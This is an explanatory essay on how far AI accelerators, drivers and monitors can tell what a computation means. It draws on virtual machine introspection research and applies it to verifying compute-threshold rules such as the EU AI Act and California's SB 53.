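# The semantic gap between what an AI chip executes and what a rule about AI models means

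## What does an AI chip receive when a model runs on it?

AI accelerators are chips that do the arithmetic of AI models. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs), mostly from NVIDIA, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Training a leading model takes large numbers of these chips, and few companies can make them, so AI governance researchers have proposed using the chips to check whether a developer complies with a law or treaty. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a small auditable processor that would monitor an accelerator's use and sign a certificate when the work has met an agreed rule.

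An AI chip executes compiled programs that multiply matrices and move data, while people write rules about models, training runs and uses. The semantic gap is the difference between the terms of a policy and the terms in which a monitor observes the system.

Suppose a rule bans training runs above 10^26 operations. Some AI laws already use thresholds of this form. During such a run, the chip receives a long series of commands, each of which is roughly an instruction to run the program at address X, in a given number of parallel copies, on the arguments at address Y. The commands don't have to include the word "training", the name of a model or a running total of operations, because a matrix product comes out the same whatever the result is for. But to apply the rule, someone or something has to trace X and Y back to a training run. This could be the operator, who runs the chips, the verifier,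 who checks the operator's compliance, or a component in the machine that both of them trust.

### The arithmetic of one layer

A transformer, the design behind current language models, is a stack of layers, and most of the computation in each layer is multiplication by matrices of weights, the numbers a model learns in training. For example, a linear layer might have an 8192 by 8192 weight matrix, which holds about 67 million weights. If its input is 4096 tokens (fragments of text), each represented by 8192 numbers, the layer multiplies a 4096 by 8192 matrix by the weight matrix.

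The output has 4096 × 8192 numbers, and each takes 8192 multiplications and about as many additions. The total is 2 × 4096 × 8192 × 8192, or about 5.5 × 10^11 operations. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives the general formula: multiplying an N by P matrix by a P by M matrix takes 2NPM operations. The limit of 10^26 operations would allow about 180 trillion matrix products of this size.

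Running an input through all the layers to get an output is the forward pass. Inference, the use of a finished model, consists only of forward passes. Training adds a backward pass, which starts from the error in the output and works back through the layers, computing how the error would change with each weight. If the layer computes C = AB, where A is the input, B the weights and L the error, the backward pass needs two more products:

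- Aᵀ(∂L/∂C), which gives the gradient for the weights
- (∂L/∂C)Bᵀ, which gives the gradient that the previous layer needs

Each of the two additional matrix multiplications in training takes another 2NPM operations. Training this layer therefore takes 6NPM operations, about 1.65 × 10^12, compared with 2NPM, about 5.5 × 10^11, for inference. When the weight matrix is square, the second additional multiplication has the same dimensions as the forward one, a 4096 by 8192 matrix times an 8192 by 8192 matrix, so the two can't be distinguished by size alone.

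The optimiser step follows the backward pass and performs the weight update that defines training. The research organisation Epoch AI points out that this step happens only after the gradients of a whole batch of examples have been combined, so it takes the same number of operations whatever the batch size. The simplest update rule adds a small multiple of the gradient to each weight, which takes one multiplication and one addition per weight. For this layer that is about 134 million operations, roughly 1/12,000 of the number in the three matrix products. Real optimisers do several times more work per weight, but the fraction stays small.

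### From model code to machine code

In the model code, the layer has a name. A programmer using a framework such as PyTorch might call it the output projection of the attention block in layer 12. If the script trains the model, it probably also has a line that creates an optimiser. Someone reading this code can tell what the layer is for, and usually whether the script trains a model or only runs one.

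The framework can represent the model as a computation graph, which consists of tensor operations and the data passing between them. Tensor operations are named mathematical steps such as a matrix product or a softmax (which turns scores into proportions that sum to one). *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) describes how compilers then rework this graph in stages. A linear layer, for instance, can become a matrix multiplication followed by an addition. The graph then no longer records the layer's purpose, but it still explicitly specifies the kind of operation, the dimensions and the order.

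Often no complete graph exists. *PyTorch + CUDA vs. XLA + TPU*, by the programmer jifengwu2k (2026), explains that in PyTorch's ordinary "eager" mode, a dispatcher sends each operation straight to code for the GPU, which executes it immediately. The model's structure is then implicit in the order of the calls.

The next product is a kernel, a compiled program that software on the host computer launches on the accelerator. A kernel may perform one tensor operation or, after fusion, several. For a common operation like this matrix product, the framework normally picks a ready-made kernel from NVIDIA's libraries. NVIDIA's compilers produce kernels in two stages. They first generate PTX, which NVIDIA's *The CUDA platform* defines as a virtual instruction set that abstracts over the instructions of real GPUs. They then translate the PTX into machine code for a particular generation of chips.

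In *What happens when you run a CUDA kernel*, Fergus Finn, a founder of the company Doubleword, follows a much simpler kernel from source code to machine code. The program adds two lists of about a million numbers, and it quickly loses its variable names. The source code has `a[i] + b[i]`. In PTX, `a[i]` is already a base address plus four times an index, because each number takes up four bytes, and computing that address takes three instructions. The machine code computes it in one instruction, uses seven physical registers in place of about ten virtual ones, and refers to the arrays by fixed positions in a bank of constant memory (0x160 for the first, 0x168 for the second and 0x170 for the result). The file with the machine code still lists the kernel's name, but the programmer could have chosen any name.

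A matrix kernel keeps a little more information. Recent NVIDIA chips have instructions that multiply tiles, which are small rectangular pieces of a matrix. Documentation from Apache TVM, an open-source compiler project, shows that such an instruction on the Blackwell generation carries a descriptor with the tile's shape and number format, such as 16-bit or 8-bit. If the compiler chooses output tiles of 128 by 256 and works through them 16 steps at a time, our layer becomes 524,288 tile multiplications. The number format can be read from the code, but the layer's dimensions usually can't, because a general-purpose kernel takes them as arguments when it starts.

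NVIDIA has since added a second intermediate code alongside PTX, called CUDA Tile IR. Its instructions work directly on tiles, which keeps the code closer to matrices for one more stage of compilation.

The machine code may not exist until the program runs. When an application supplies only PTX, the driver compiles it then and saves a copy. Upgrading the driver discards that copy, so the same PTX can reach the same chip as different machine code after an upgrade.

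### From the driver to the silicon

The driver is software on the host computer that prepares work for the accelerator and submits it. A launch involves very little information. NVIDIA's *NVAPI Reference Documentation* (2026) lists six fields: a handle to the function, two sets of dimensions that determine how many parallel threads run and how they are grouped, an amount of shared memory, a pointer to the arguments, and their size.

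Finn worked out what happens to this kernel launch on its way to an RTX 4090. The driver builds a 256-byte descriptor containing the numbers 4096 and 256, for 4096 blocks of 256 threads, along with the location of the kernel, the address of its arguments and an address at which to signal completion. The host software had looked the kernel up by name, but the descriptor identifies it only by location. Our matrix product, which is a projection in layer 12 in the model code, would appear in the descriptor as 1,024 blocks of threads, one per output tile. AMD's GPUs work in much the same way. The documentation of gem5, a hardware simulator, describes their launch packet, which contains the grid sizes, the argument address and an "opaque handle" to the code.

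The descriptor travels through a command queue. On NVIDIA hardware, the driver writes commands into a region of host memory called the pushbuffer and adds an entry to a ring of pointers so that the GPU can find them. It then writes to a special register, the doorbell, which prompts the GPU to fetch the commands. The part of the driver that writes the commands is closed-source, so outsiders could not easily see them. For *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*, Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026) modified the open-source part of the driver so that every write to the doorbell froze the program, which gave them time to copy the complete batch of commands.

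One of their decoded listings is a command to transfer 64 megabytes, consisting of a source address, a destination address, a length and some flags. The length, 67,108,864 bytes, happens to equal the size of our layer's input in 16-bit numbers. Apart from the addresses, the command would have been the same for 64 megabytes of weights, customers' questions or weather simulation data.

Commands do not always correspond one to one with kernels. A feature called CUDA Graphs lets a program define a sequence of kernels once and launch the whole sequence repeatedly. Yan and colleagues launched chains of up to 2,000 kernels. The longest chain took 45,476 bytes of commands under an older version of NVIDIA's software. Under CUDA 13.0, it took a single write to the doorbell and 2,216 bytes of commands, little more than one byte per kernel. Many of the commands used internal NVIDIA terms with no public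 documentation, and the researchers declined to guess what they meant.

The chip also runs firmware, which is manufacturer-signed code, on its own management processors. According to Petrie and Aarne, NVIDIA reportedly puts between 10 and 40 small processor cores on each GPU for such work. Some of them form the GPU System Processor, which communicates with the part of the driver inside the operating-system kernel and can reach everything on the GPU, including the memory controllers. This gives firmware very broad access, but only to addresses and bytes. A monitor in firmware also may not observe each launch, because in the path that Finn traced, the GPU's front-end hardware fetches the commands from the queue and passes the descriptor on.

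A distributor circuit then spreads the blocks of threads over the chip's processing units, which fetch and execute machine instructions. The RTX 4090 has 128 of these units. For Finn's kernel, they mainly perform two loads, an addition and a store, about a million times. For ours, they mainly perform loads, tile multiplications and stores. When the last block finishes, the chip writes an agreed value to an agreed address, and the host can go on to the next operation.

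A running chip provides two kinds of measurement. Performance counters are circuits that count events inside the chip, such as instructions issued or bytes read from memory. Finn's vector addition ran for 10.78 microseconds. In that time, memory traffic was at about 80 per cent of its maximum, and the processing units were issuing instructions only about 5 per cent of the time. An engineer can infer from this that the kernel spent most of its time waiting for data, but not what the data was. Telemetry is coarser and consists of readings the chip reports about itself, such as power, temperature and utilisation. Petrie and Aarne see an advantage in measuring power because it is hard to falsify without physical changes to the hardware. They list it with memory contents, kernels, network traffic and performance counters as possible evidence about a workload.

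### Chips that receive whole programs

TPUs get their work in larger pieces. Google's compiler for them, XLA, takes [model graphs](#) 

from a framework and compiles them into machine instructions, as OpenXLA's *XLA architecture* sets out. Even PyTorch changes its habits on a TPU. Its documentation describes how PyTorch holds operations back, gathers them into a graph and compiles them together once the program needs a result.

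In *From JAX to VLIW*, Patrick Toulme compiled eight lines of code for a TPU. The code resembled a small piece of a transformer: a matrix product, a normalisation, a softmax and another matrix product. The compiler reduced about 25 operations to five fused kernels, totalling 250 instruction bundles. It also produced a top-level program of 174 bundles that loads the data and calls the five kernels in order. This one program contains the full order of the kernels, which an observer of a GPU in eager mode would have to piece together from separate launches.

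Compilation removes the operations' names, as it does on a GPU. Early in the process, each operation still had a label such as "softmax/exp", with the file and line it came from. The compiler later renamed the matrix product "convolution". Toulme thinks this is probably because both run on the same matrix hardware. The final instructions are loads, pushes into the matrix unit and stores, with numerical markers for profiling tools, and the readable names in Toulme's listings are comments.

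A compiled TPU program can cover an entire training step, including the forward pass, backward pass and weight update, which is far more than a GPU receives in one ordinary launch. But the loop that repeats the step, perhaps hundreds of thousands of times and on thousands of chips, commonly runs on the host computers. The 10^26 operations in the rule are summed over the whole loop, which no single chip receives.

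## What did security researchers learn from watching virtual machines from below?

A virtual machine behaves like a complete computer, with its own processor, memory and disk, but shares real hardware with other virtual machines. A program called the hypervisor runs underneath and divides the hardware among them. Each virtual machine runs an ordinary operating system, such as Linux or Windows, which engineers call the guest. Cloud companies rent out virtual machines.

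A hypervisor has roughly the same problem as an AI chip. It can access everything a guest virtual machine does with the hardware, but only as register values, memory pages and disk blocks, whereas security policies concern files, users and running programs. Security researchers have worked on this problem since 2001, so there is a long record of which methods work and what each depends on.

### A monitor beneath the operating system

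Two computer scientists at the University of Michigan described the semantic gap in 2001. They wanted to move a computer's whole operating system into a virtual machine and run security services underneath it, where an intruder who had taken over the operating system couldn't switch them off. But these services would operate below the abstractions that the operating system provides, such as files. A service that checks the integrity of files would need information about how the operating system arranges them on disk.

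Security researchers observed that recovering the full meaning of a virtual machine's activity requires re-implementing the guest operating system's abstractions in or below the virtual machine. They also observed that many operating systems share a few generic abstractions, such as address spaces, threads, network protocols and file-system formats, which a hypervisor can reconstruct from the way the guest manipulates the hardware. On x86 processors, for example, a register called CR3 holds the location of the current process's page tables, which map the addresses a program uses to physical memory. Each process has its own CR3 value, so a hypervisor can detect a switch between processes when the value changes, without knowing anything about the guest's design.

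Some services require very little interpretation of what a virtual machine is doing. One of the Michigan proposals was a secure log from which an administrator could replay everything the machine had done. The hypervisor saves a copy of the machine's state, then records only outside input and the exact moment at which each input or timer interrupt arrives, because the machine can't compute these for itself. The processor will repeat the same instructions when given the saved state and this record, so nobody has to store the instructions or work out what they were for.

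The data is interpreted later, when the administrator asks which network connection led to a change in the password file. The analysis tool needs to know the file format at that point. A monitor for accelerators could also record at one level and interpret at another.

In 2003, Garfinkel and Rosenblum named this kind of inspection virtual machine introspection in *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* and built a prototype called Livewire. They relied on three properties of hypervisors: isolation (software in the guest can't alter the monitor), inspection (the monitor can read all of the guest's registers, memory and devices), and interposition (the monitor can intervene when the guest attempts certain operations). These properties gave Livewire access to the guest's raw state, but interpreting it required Garfinkel and Rosenblum's knowledge of the guest's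 internal structures. They acknowledged that an intruder who changed those structures could reduce the monitor's visibility.

The main argument for trusting a hypervisor more than an operating system is that it is smaller. *SoK*, a 2014 survey of the field by Jain, Baig and colleagues, counted half a million lines of code in the Xen hypervisor and 12 million in Linux. Over about eight years, people reported 24 vulnerabilities in Xen and 903 in the core of Linux.

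### Listing the running processes

The standard example is a hypervisor that has to list the processes (running programs) in a Linux guest. An administrator inside the guest would type `ps`. From below, a monitor can do it like this:

1. Read CR3 to find the page tables. Without them, the monitor can't translate the guest's addresses into locations in physical memory.
2. Find a starting point. Linux keeps a linked list of process descriptors, which are blocks of memory that each describe one process. The root of the list is called `init_task`, and the monitor's programmer can look up its address for a particular build of Linux.
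3. Translate that address and read the bytes stored there.
4. Apply the definition of a process descriptor. Suppose the definition puts the process's number 1,200 bytes from the start and its name 1,700 bytes from the start. The monitor reads a number at the first position and text at the second.
5. Follow the pointer to the next descriptor, and repeat until the list comes back to its beginning.

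The output might include "4312, sshd". Nothing in memory labels those bytes as a number and a name, so the output is right only if the definition matches the guest's exact Linux build. If an update inserts an eight-byte field before the process number, the monitor will read the wrong bytes and may still produce a plausible number.

The layout of kernel data structures changes often. According to Jain and colleagues, a new version of Linux came out every two or three months, and any new version or a different compiler could move the fields. The process descriptor had more than 50 fields in one version they cite, and a typical running system contained 29,488 instances of 231 core types of data structure.

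Timing also causes problems. An operating system changes its lists in several steps, so a monitor that reads memory halfway through may find an invalid pointer. Pausing the guest at a suitable moment solves that, but some facts don't appear in any single snapshot. A packet queued for the network, for instance, carries no record of the process that sent it. Scans also take between tens of milliseconds and several minutes, so most monitors run them only occasionally. One system with a 50-millisecond scan kept its overhead to 1 per cent by scanning every five seconds.

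### What each method takes on trust

Jain and colleagues sorted the field's methods into five families, and asked what each one has to assume about the guest.

In the oldest family of methods, an expert writes the definitions by hand. This works only if the expert knows the guest's exact version and the guest is not actively malicious. The work is slow. *Virtuoso* (Dolan-Gavitt, Leek and colleagues, 2011) mentions a security vendor that spent 60 hours reverse engineering the new networking code in Windows Vista.

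The second family automates this. Software derives the definitions from the guest's source code, or from watching a clean copy run, and then searches the monitored guest for memory that matches. This approach assumes that the monitored guest behaves like the clean copy, that software can learn all the rules that matter for security, and that any violation lasts until the next scan.

A few of these researchers used a cleverer test, in which they changed the fields of a data structure in a clean guest and noted which changes crashed the guest. A rule found this way describes something the operating system must preserve to keep running, so it's a much better basis for a monitor than a pattern that merely held during observation.

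A third approach is to put a small reporting program inside the guest and have the hypervisor protect its memory. The program can call the guest's own functions, which avoids most of the guesswork about what the bytes in memory mean. But this works only if the guest runs the program and its functions return accurate results.

Tools in the fourth family run in a second, trusted virtual machine and read the first one's memory. *Virtuoso*, by Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues, generates such tools automatically. A programmer writes a short program that asks Windows for its list of processes, and an emulator records every instruction that Windows executes in response. *Virtuoso* then works backwards from the answer, keeps the instructions that contributed to it, and translates them into a program that reads another machine's memory. One recording captures only one path through the code, so the researchers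 needed about a dozen to get a fairly reliable process lister. They produced six tools for each of three operating systems, including Haiku, which they chose because they didn't know how it worked inside.

In 2012, Fu and Lin's *Space Traveling across VM* removed the need for recordings. They ran a complete, clean copy of Linux in the trusted machine and redirected selected data reads to the monitored machine's memory. An unmodified `ps` then listed the monitored machine's processes. The method worked for 15 common tools on 20 versions of Linux, with an average slowdown of 9.3 times. Every tool of this kind assumes that the trusted copy and the monitored machine's system work the same way.

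The last family protects the code that the others depend on. The hypervisor prevents the guest from modifying its own executable code, and may also block any code whose hash (a short digital fingerprint) is not on an administrator's allowlist. One has to trust the initial copy of the operating system and the administrator's judgement about additions to it. A similar allowlist for accelerator kernels would be less informative, because a match would show that a particular matrix-multiplication kernel ran, but not whether it ran for training or inference.

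### The weak gap and the strong gap

By 2014, people were using "semantic gap" for two different problems, which Jain and colleagues named separately. The weak semantic gap, which they considered largely solved, is the engineering problem of building tools that recover meaning from a guest that behaves normally. The strong semantic gap, which they considered open, is the problem of recovering meaning from a guest that may be malicious. Software that controls the guest can alter or disguise the structures a monitor relies on, so the monitor may report something false even when it applies its definitions correctly.

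To close the strong semantic gap, a tool's builders couldn't assume that the guest had behaved honestly while they studied it. They also couldn't rely on conclusions from the guest's source code without checking them against the running system.

The same distinction applies to accelerators. An operator who runs standard software and wants an accurate account of what each chip is doing faces only the weak gap, while a verifier checking that operator's compliance with a treaty faces the strong one. The verifier also starts from a worse position than the virtual-machine researchers did. They usually assumed that an intruder had compromised an operating system that was originally clean, so there was a clean copy to learn from. The operator may have written the training software itself, and the verifier may have no trusted version to compare it with.

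Jain and colleagues suggested a partial solution called paraverification, which they took from an earlier system, InkTag. Most introspection research had tried to leave the guest unmodified. Paraverification changes the guest slightly so that it supplies evidence about its own actions that the hypervisor can check without trusting the guest.

Suppose an application asks the operating system to make a file available in its memory and also reports the request to the hypervisor. When the operating system changes the page tables to carry out the request, it tells the hypervisor which request the change is for. The hypervisor then checks that the change affects the right region of memory, that the processor's registers hold sensible values when the application resumes, and that the contents match stored hashes of the file.

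InkTag trusted the application and distrusted only the operating system, an advantage that a verifier might lack. Jain and colleagues said this made InkTag unsuitable for introspection without changes, because the applications may be suspect too. They still thought that forcing an untrusted system to help with its own inspection was promising. Checking an accelerator operator's declaration follows the same pattern, since the operator states what the computation means and the verifier tests that statement.

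### Virtual machines that their hypervisor can't read

Researchers have continued to work on the weak gap. *Bridging the Semantic Gap in Virtual Machine Introspection and Forensic Memory Analysis* (2025) applies machine learning to raw memory to find the regions most likely to contain security-relevant structures. *Inside Out* (2026) introduced a framework that runs monitors as lightweight virtual machines beside the hypervisor, which avoids the long pauses of earlier tools. *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps* (2026) still treats interpreting raw bytes as the classic case of a mismatch that also occurs elsewhere, such as when an application handles input as text and the next program executes it as a command.

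The larger change since 2014 is the confidential virtual machine, in which the processor encrypts the guest's memory and blocks the hypervisor from reading it. AMD, Intel and Arm have all designed versions. Banks and hospitals want this because they may not trust the cloud company. But attackers can still break into these machines over the network, and now nobody can inspect them from below.

*00SEVen* (Schwarz and Rossow, 2024) restored inspection for AMD's confidential virtual machines, which have four privilege levels. It puts a monitoring program at the highest level and the guest operating system at a lower one, so the monitor can read the guest but the guest can't read the monitor. The monitor reports to the machine's owner over an encrypted connection. The design assumes that the intruder and the cloud company are not working together, since the company could help the intruder remove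 evidence before an inspection.

Arm's design has no such levels inside the virtual machine, so *RealmEye* (Qu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) puts the monitor in a small trusted program that manages the confidential machines from below and that the hypervisor can't reach. The monitor schedules its own scans, so the hypervisor can't give warning of them. To list processes, it reads a register that points to the current process's descriptor and then follows the list, much as in the procedure above. On a simulator (there was no commercial hardware yet), listing 50 processes took about 1.16 million processor cycles, and the list included a process missing from the guest's own `ps` output.

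Qu and colleagues' claim that their results don't depend on the guest's operating system, even if an intruder controls it fully, seems too strong. The monitor does bypass the guest's tools, but it takes the positions of the fields from a known build of the guest's kernel, and that same kernel maintains the list and sets the register. The monitor runs in a well-protected place, but most of the strong semantic gap remains.

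In both of these projects on confidential machines, the owner wants the inspection and helps set it up. An accelerator's owner may instead want to keep its contents secret from a verifier, and the chip's designers decide in advance whether any component can inspect them without the owner's consent.

### Disks that infer files

Hypervisors are general-purpose software, but storage research offers a precedent for a device interpreting its own work. A disk receives commands to read or write numbered blocks, and the commands don't indicate which blocks belong to the same file, or even which blocks hold files. In *Semantically-Smart Disk Systems* (2003), Sivathanu, Prabhakaran and colleagues wanted disks to recover this information without changing the commands, so that a disk could, for example, fetch the rest of a file in advance.

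The researchers considered three ways to give the disk information about the file system. The manufacturer could build in a description, the file system could supply one, or the disk could infer one. They chose inference and wrote a tool that performs known operations on the host computer while software at the disk records the results. If the tool writes a file full of a recognisable pattern, the blocks with the pattern must be the file's data. If the only other block that should have changed is the record describing the file, then the remaining changed block must be that record.

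After this preparation, the disk can interpret ordinary traffic. These file systems keep a map with one bit for each possible file record. When a bit changes from 0 to 1, someone has created a file, and when it changes back to 0, someone has deleted it.

The method depends on disk formats rarely changing. Sivathanu and colleagues expected this, because people need to read their old disks, and they pointed out that one widely used format had hardly changed in nearly 20 years. Three years later, in the same group's retrospective, *Semantically-Smart Disk Systems*, Arpaci-Dusseau, Arpaci-Dusseau and colleagues reported that they had stopped developing the inference tool because there were few file systems and these changed slowly, so it was simpler to build the descriptions in.

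The live traffic was harder to interpret than the formats, because file systems hold changes in memory, reorder them and sometimes never write them to disk. By the time new data for a block reaches the disk, the block may belong to a different file from the one the disk last had on record. The group started with the Linux file system ext2 because it looked simple, but it proved the most difficult, since it writes blocks in any order.

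The harm a wrong inference does depends on how it is used. The group built a disk that permanently erases the contents of deleted files, so one wrong inference would destroy somebody's data. When they were unsure about a block, they erased the traces of older data and preserved the current contents. They also had to make two small changes to the ext2 file system. The disk was about 10 per cent slower than one with perfect information. Arpaci-Dusseau and colleagues doubted that a conservative industry would adopt anything so complex, but thought it might accept smarter prefetching, where a mistake only slows things down a little. A monitor used to accuse an operator of breaking a treaty is more like the disk that erases files, because a mistake could do serious harm.

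### What does a training program have to keep?

Some of this experience transfers directly to accelerators. The 64-megabyte transfer command in the previous section is as uninformative as a disk write, and similar methods should help with both. Most AI software also uses shared building blocks, such as PyTorch and NVIDIA's ready-made kernels. If an operator uses these, a monitor's builders can run the same software, record what the chip receives, and learn to recognise it. This is another case of the weak gap. Generic abstractions, such as matrix products and their number formats, should be the easiest to recover, as the Michigan researchers found with address spaces.

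Stable formats are much scarcer on accelerators. People keep disks for decades, but nobody needs to read an accelerator's working memory after the job finishes, so a programmer can rearrange it for every run. Driver upgrades can also change the machine code.

A monitor observing AI chips also has less to find. When a policy for a virtual machine mentions a process, the monitor has to locate that process's descriptor in the guest's memory. A training run has no equivalent descriptor, because chips can execute the run without one.

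The crash test suggests a way to look for something more dependable. An operating system crashes if certain structures are wrong, because a lot of code relies on them. The next step is to ask what a training program would similarly have to keep intact.

Training, by definition, has to change some weights and use the changed weights in later steps. In the example layer from the previous section, the weights take up 128 megabytes in a 16-bit format. They can stay the same for millions of requests during inference, whereas ordinary training rewrites them at every optimiser step. One snapshot wouldn't be enough, but a monitor that could find the weights and compare them over time would have real evidence of training.

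Changes to the weights in memory would be imperfect evidence of training, however. The weights also change when an inference service loads a different model, and some common kinds of fine-tuning leave the original weights fixed and change only a small set of additional ones. The monitor would also first have to find the weights among many other large blocks of numbers, some of which change constantly during inference.

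Computing the gradient for the weights also requires the layer's input, A (64 megabytes in the example layer). An inference program can overwrite A once no later step of the forward pass needs it. A training program needs A again in the backward pass, so it must either store A until then or recompute it, which takes memory or time that inference doesn't need. Some training methods don't use gradients, but they usually need far more computation for large models.

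Training depends less on its other familiar features. For example, popular optimisers store running averages for each weight, but the simplest update rule doesn't.

These requirements come from the mathematics of training and the amount of computation it takes, and breaking them doesn't usually cause a crash. If a programmer replaces an exact gradient with a rough one, the model may still learn, but more slowly or less well. The equivalent of the crash test would be to change one feature of a training program at a time and measure how much extra computation it takes to reach the same result. If removing a feature makes training take far more computation, a monitor could reasonably look for that feature, though a determined operator could still remove it and use the extra computation.

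## Which terms in a rule about AI can be read off a chip at all?

Even if a monitor caught a chip changing a model's weights, a regulator would still have to compare that with the wording of a rule. The EU's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's official online text, a model is presumed to belong to this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total.

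California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has a threshold of 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change by the developer. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, says the model must also be general in its output, adaptable to many tasks and trained on broad data.

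Executive Order 14110, a similar federal rule, required developers to report any system whose training took more than 10^26 operations (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, 2025). The order was revoked on 20 January 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025).

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of AI far smarter than humans, has a stricter proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and further training of existing models above 10^23. People could keep using the models they already have.

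The terms in these rules fall into four groups, depending on what someone would need to know to apply them.

| Group | Examples | What one chip can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about one chip | Operations, number format, bytes moved | A direct count |
| Sums over chips and months | A training run, "cumulative" computation | One part of the sum |
| Identity | Which model this is, whether it is a modified copy | An exact match with a known copy |
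| Facts about the world | Purpose, military use, a company's revenue | Indirect clues at most |

### Counting on one chip

A chip can count its own operations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that NVIDIA's H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic to other chips. The number of operations can also be calculated from a count of tile multiplications. In the example layer from the first section, each tile multiplication takes 2 × 128 × 256 × 16 operations, or about a million, so 524,288 of them take 5.5 × 10^11. The H100's counters were designed for debugging, so an operator might be able to falsify their readings, but an accurate count needs very little interpretation.

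Different rules require different counts. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how to apply the EU threshold, every operation counts once, whatever its precision. Scher and colleagues would use either the plain total or the equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. Suppose a run takes 6 × 10^23 operations on 32-bit numbers. The plain total is below their limit of 10^24, but if a 32-bit operation counts as two 16-bit ones, the run comes to 1.2 × 10^24 and would be illegal. A chip could supply either figure, since the instructions specify the number format.

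Recomputation is harder to deal with. To save memory, a training program may repeat the forward pass instead of storing each layer's input. The European Commission lets developers leave these repeated operations out of the total they report. If a program repeats the whole forward pass, the chips perform about 8 operations for every 6 that the developer has to report. A model with a reported total of 0.9 × 10^25 operations would therefore show 1.2 × 10^25 on the counters, which is above the threshold. To correct for this, a monitor would have to recognise which forward passes were repeats.

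### Adding up a training run

For a large language model there is a simple estimate of the training total. As in the example layer, each weight accounts for 2 operations per token in the forward pass and 4 in the backward pass, which gives

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters (nearly all of them weights) and D is the number of training tokens. The estimate works for dense models, which use all their weights on every token.

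Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. This is above the EU threshold, 36 times the draft treaty's limit, and about a third of California's threshold.

If 16,000 chips share the work equally, each performs 2.25 × 10^21 operations. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, this takes 65 days. At the same speed, a single chip would need almost 800 years to reach the EU threshold of 10^25 operations.

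So somebody has to know which chips worked on the run, and when. The European Commission lets developers estimate the total either with the formula above (with P in place of N) or by multiplying the number of chips by the time, the peak speed and the average utilisation. Either estimate should be accurate to within 30 per cent. Developers already have all these figures, but outsiders usually don't. Ansari points out that the EU and US thresholds have relied on developers' own reports, with no independent technical check. That may change in California, where the Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and consider whether outsiders could verify which developers they cover.

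Even a complete and honestly reported set of counter readings might not distinguish training from inference, because inference can produce the same numbers. A forward pass takes 2N operations per token, or 8 × 10^11 for this model. The 3.6 × 10^25 operations in the training run would be enough to process 45 trillion tokens, or about 690 billion a day for 65 days. A chatbot with 100 million daily users would reach that total if each user averaged 6,900 tokens a day, including prompts and answers. It might need more chips or more time than the training run, since generating answers uses the hardware less efficiently, but the final count would be the same.

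### The three matrix products

A monitor that also records the dimensions of each matrix product has more information. The sizes of the products that a linear layer needs in training follow from the derivation in the first section.

Suppose the layer's input A has T rows, one for each token, and d_in columns. The weight matrix B is d_in by d_out, and the output is C = AB. For token t, output number j is

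C_tj = Σ_i A_ti B_ij

Let G be the gradient of the error L with respect to the output, which the backward pass has already computed by the time it reaches this layer. The weight B_ij affects output number j of every token, and its effect on token t is proportional to A_ti. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂B_ij = Σ_t A_ti G_tj

which is one entry of the matrix AᵀG. The input A_ti affects all the output numbers of token t, so

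∂L/∂A_ti = Σ_j G_tj B_ij

which is one entry of GBᵀ. All three products take the same number of operations, but their shapes differ. The right-hand column gives the sizes for a layer that expands each of 4096 tokens from 8192 numbers to 28,672.

| Product | Dimensions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Output, AB | (T × d_in) times (d_in × d_out) | (4096 × 8192) times (8192 × 28,672) |
| Input gradient, GBᵀ | (T × d_out) times (d_out × d_in) | (4096 × 28,672) times (28,672 × 8192) |
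| Weight gradient, AᵀG | (d_in × T) times (T × d_out) | (8192 × 4096) times (4096 × 28,672) |

The input gradient is hard to distinguish from a forward pass by size, because transformers commonly follow an expanding matrix like this one with another that shrinks each token back to 8192 numbers, and the forward pass through that second matrix has the same dimensions. The weight gradient is more distinctive, because its sum runs over the tokens and its result has the shape of the weight matrix.

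But if T, d_in and d_out are all 8192, all three products multiply one 8192 by 8192 matrix by another. The model's design fixes the two widths, but the operator can largely choose T, the number of tokens a chip processes at once. In a model with square layers, the operator could set T equal to the width, so that the three products look like three batches of inference. The monitor would then have to tell training from inference by something other than size, such as the order of the products or what happens to their results.

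### Inference that counts as training

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, some procedure scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Writing the answers is ordinary inference, and it can be most of the computation.

Generating a token takes about 2N operations and training on it takes 6N. If the developer trains once on everything the model generates, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations. That share rises quickly when the developer discards samples. In a European Commission example about synthetic data in general, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. If the samples are equally long, generation takes 200 units of work and training takes 60, so generation accounts for 77 per cent of the total.

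Generation usually takes an even larger share of the chips' time. A model writes an answer one token at a time, and the chip has to read the weights again for each round of tokens, so much of its arithmetic hardware sits idle. If generation runs at a fifth of the speed of training, even a developer who discards nothing spends more than 60 per cent of the chips' time on generation.

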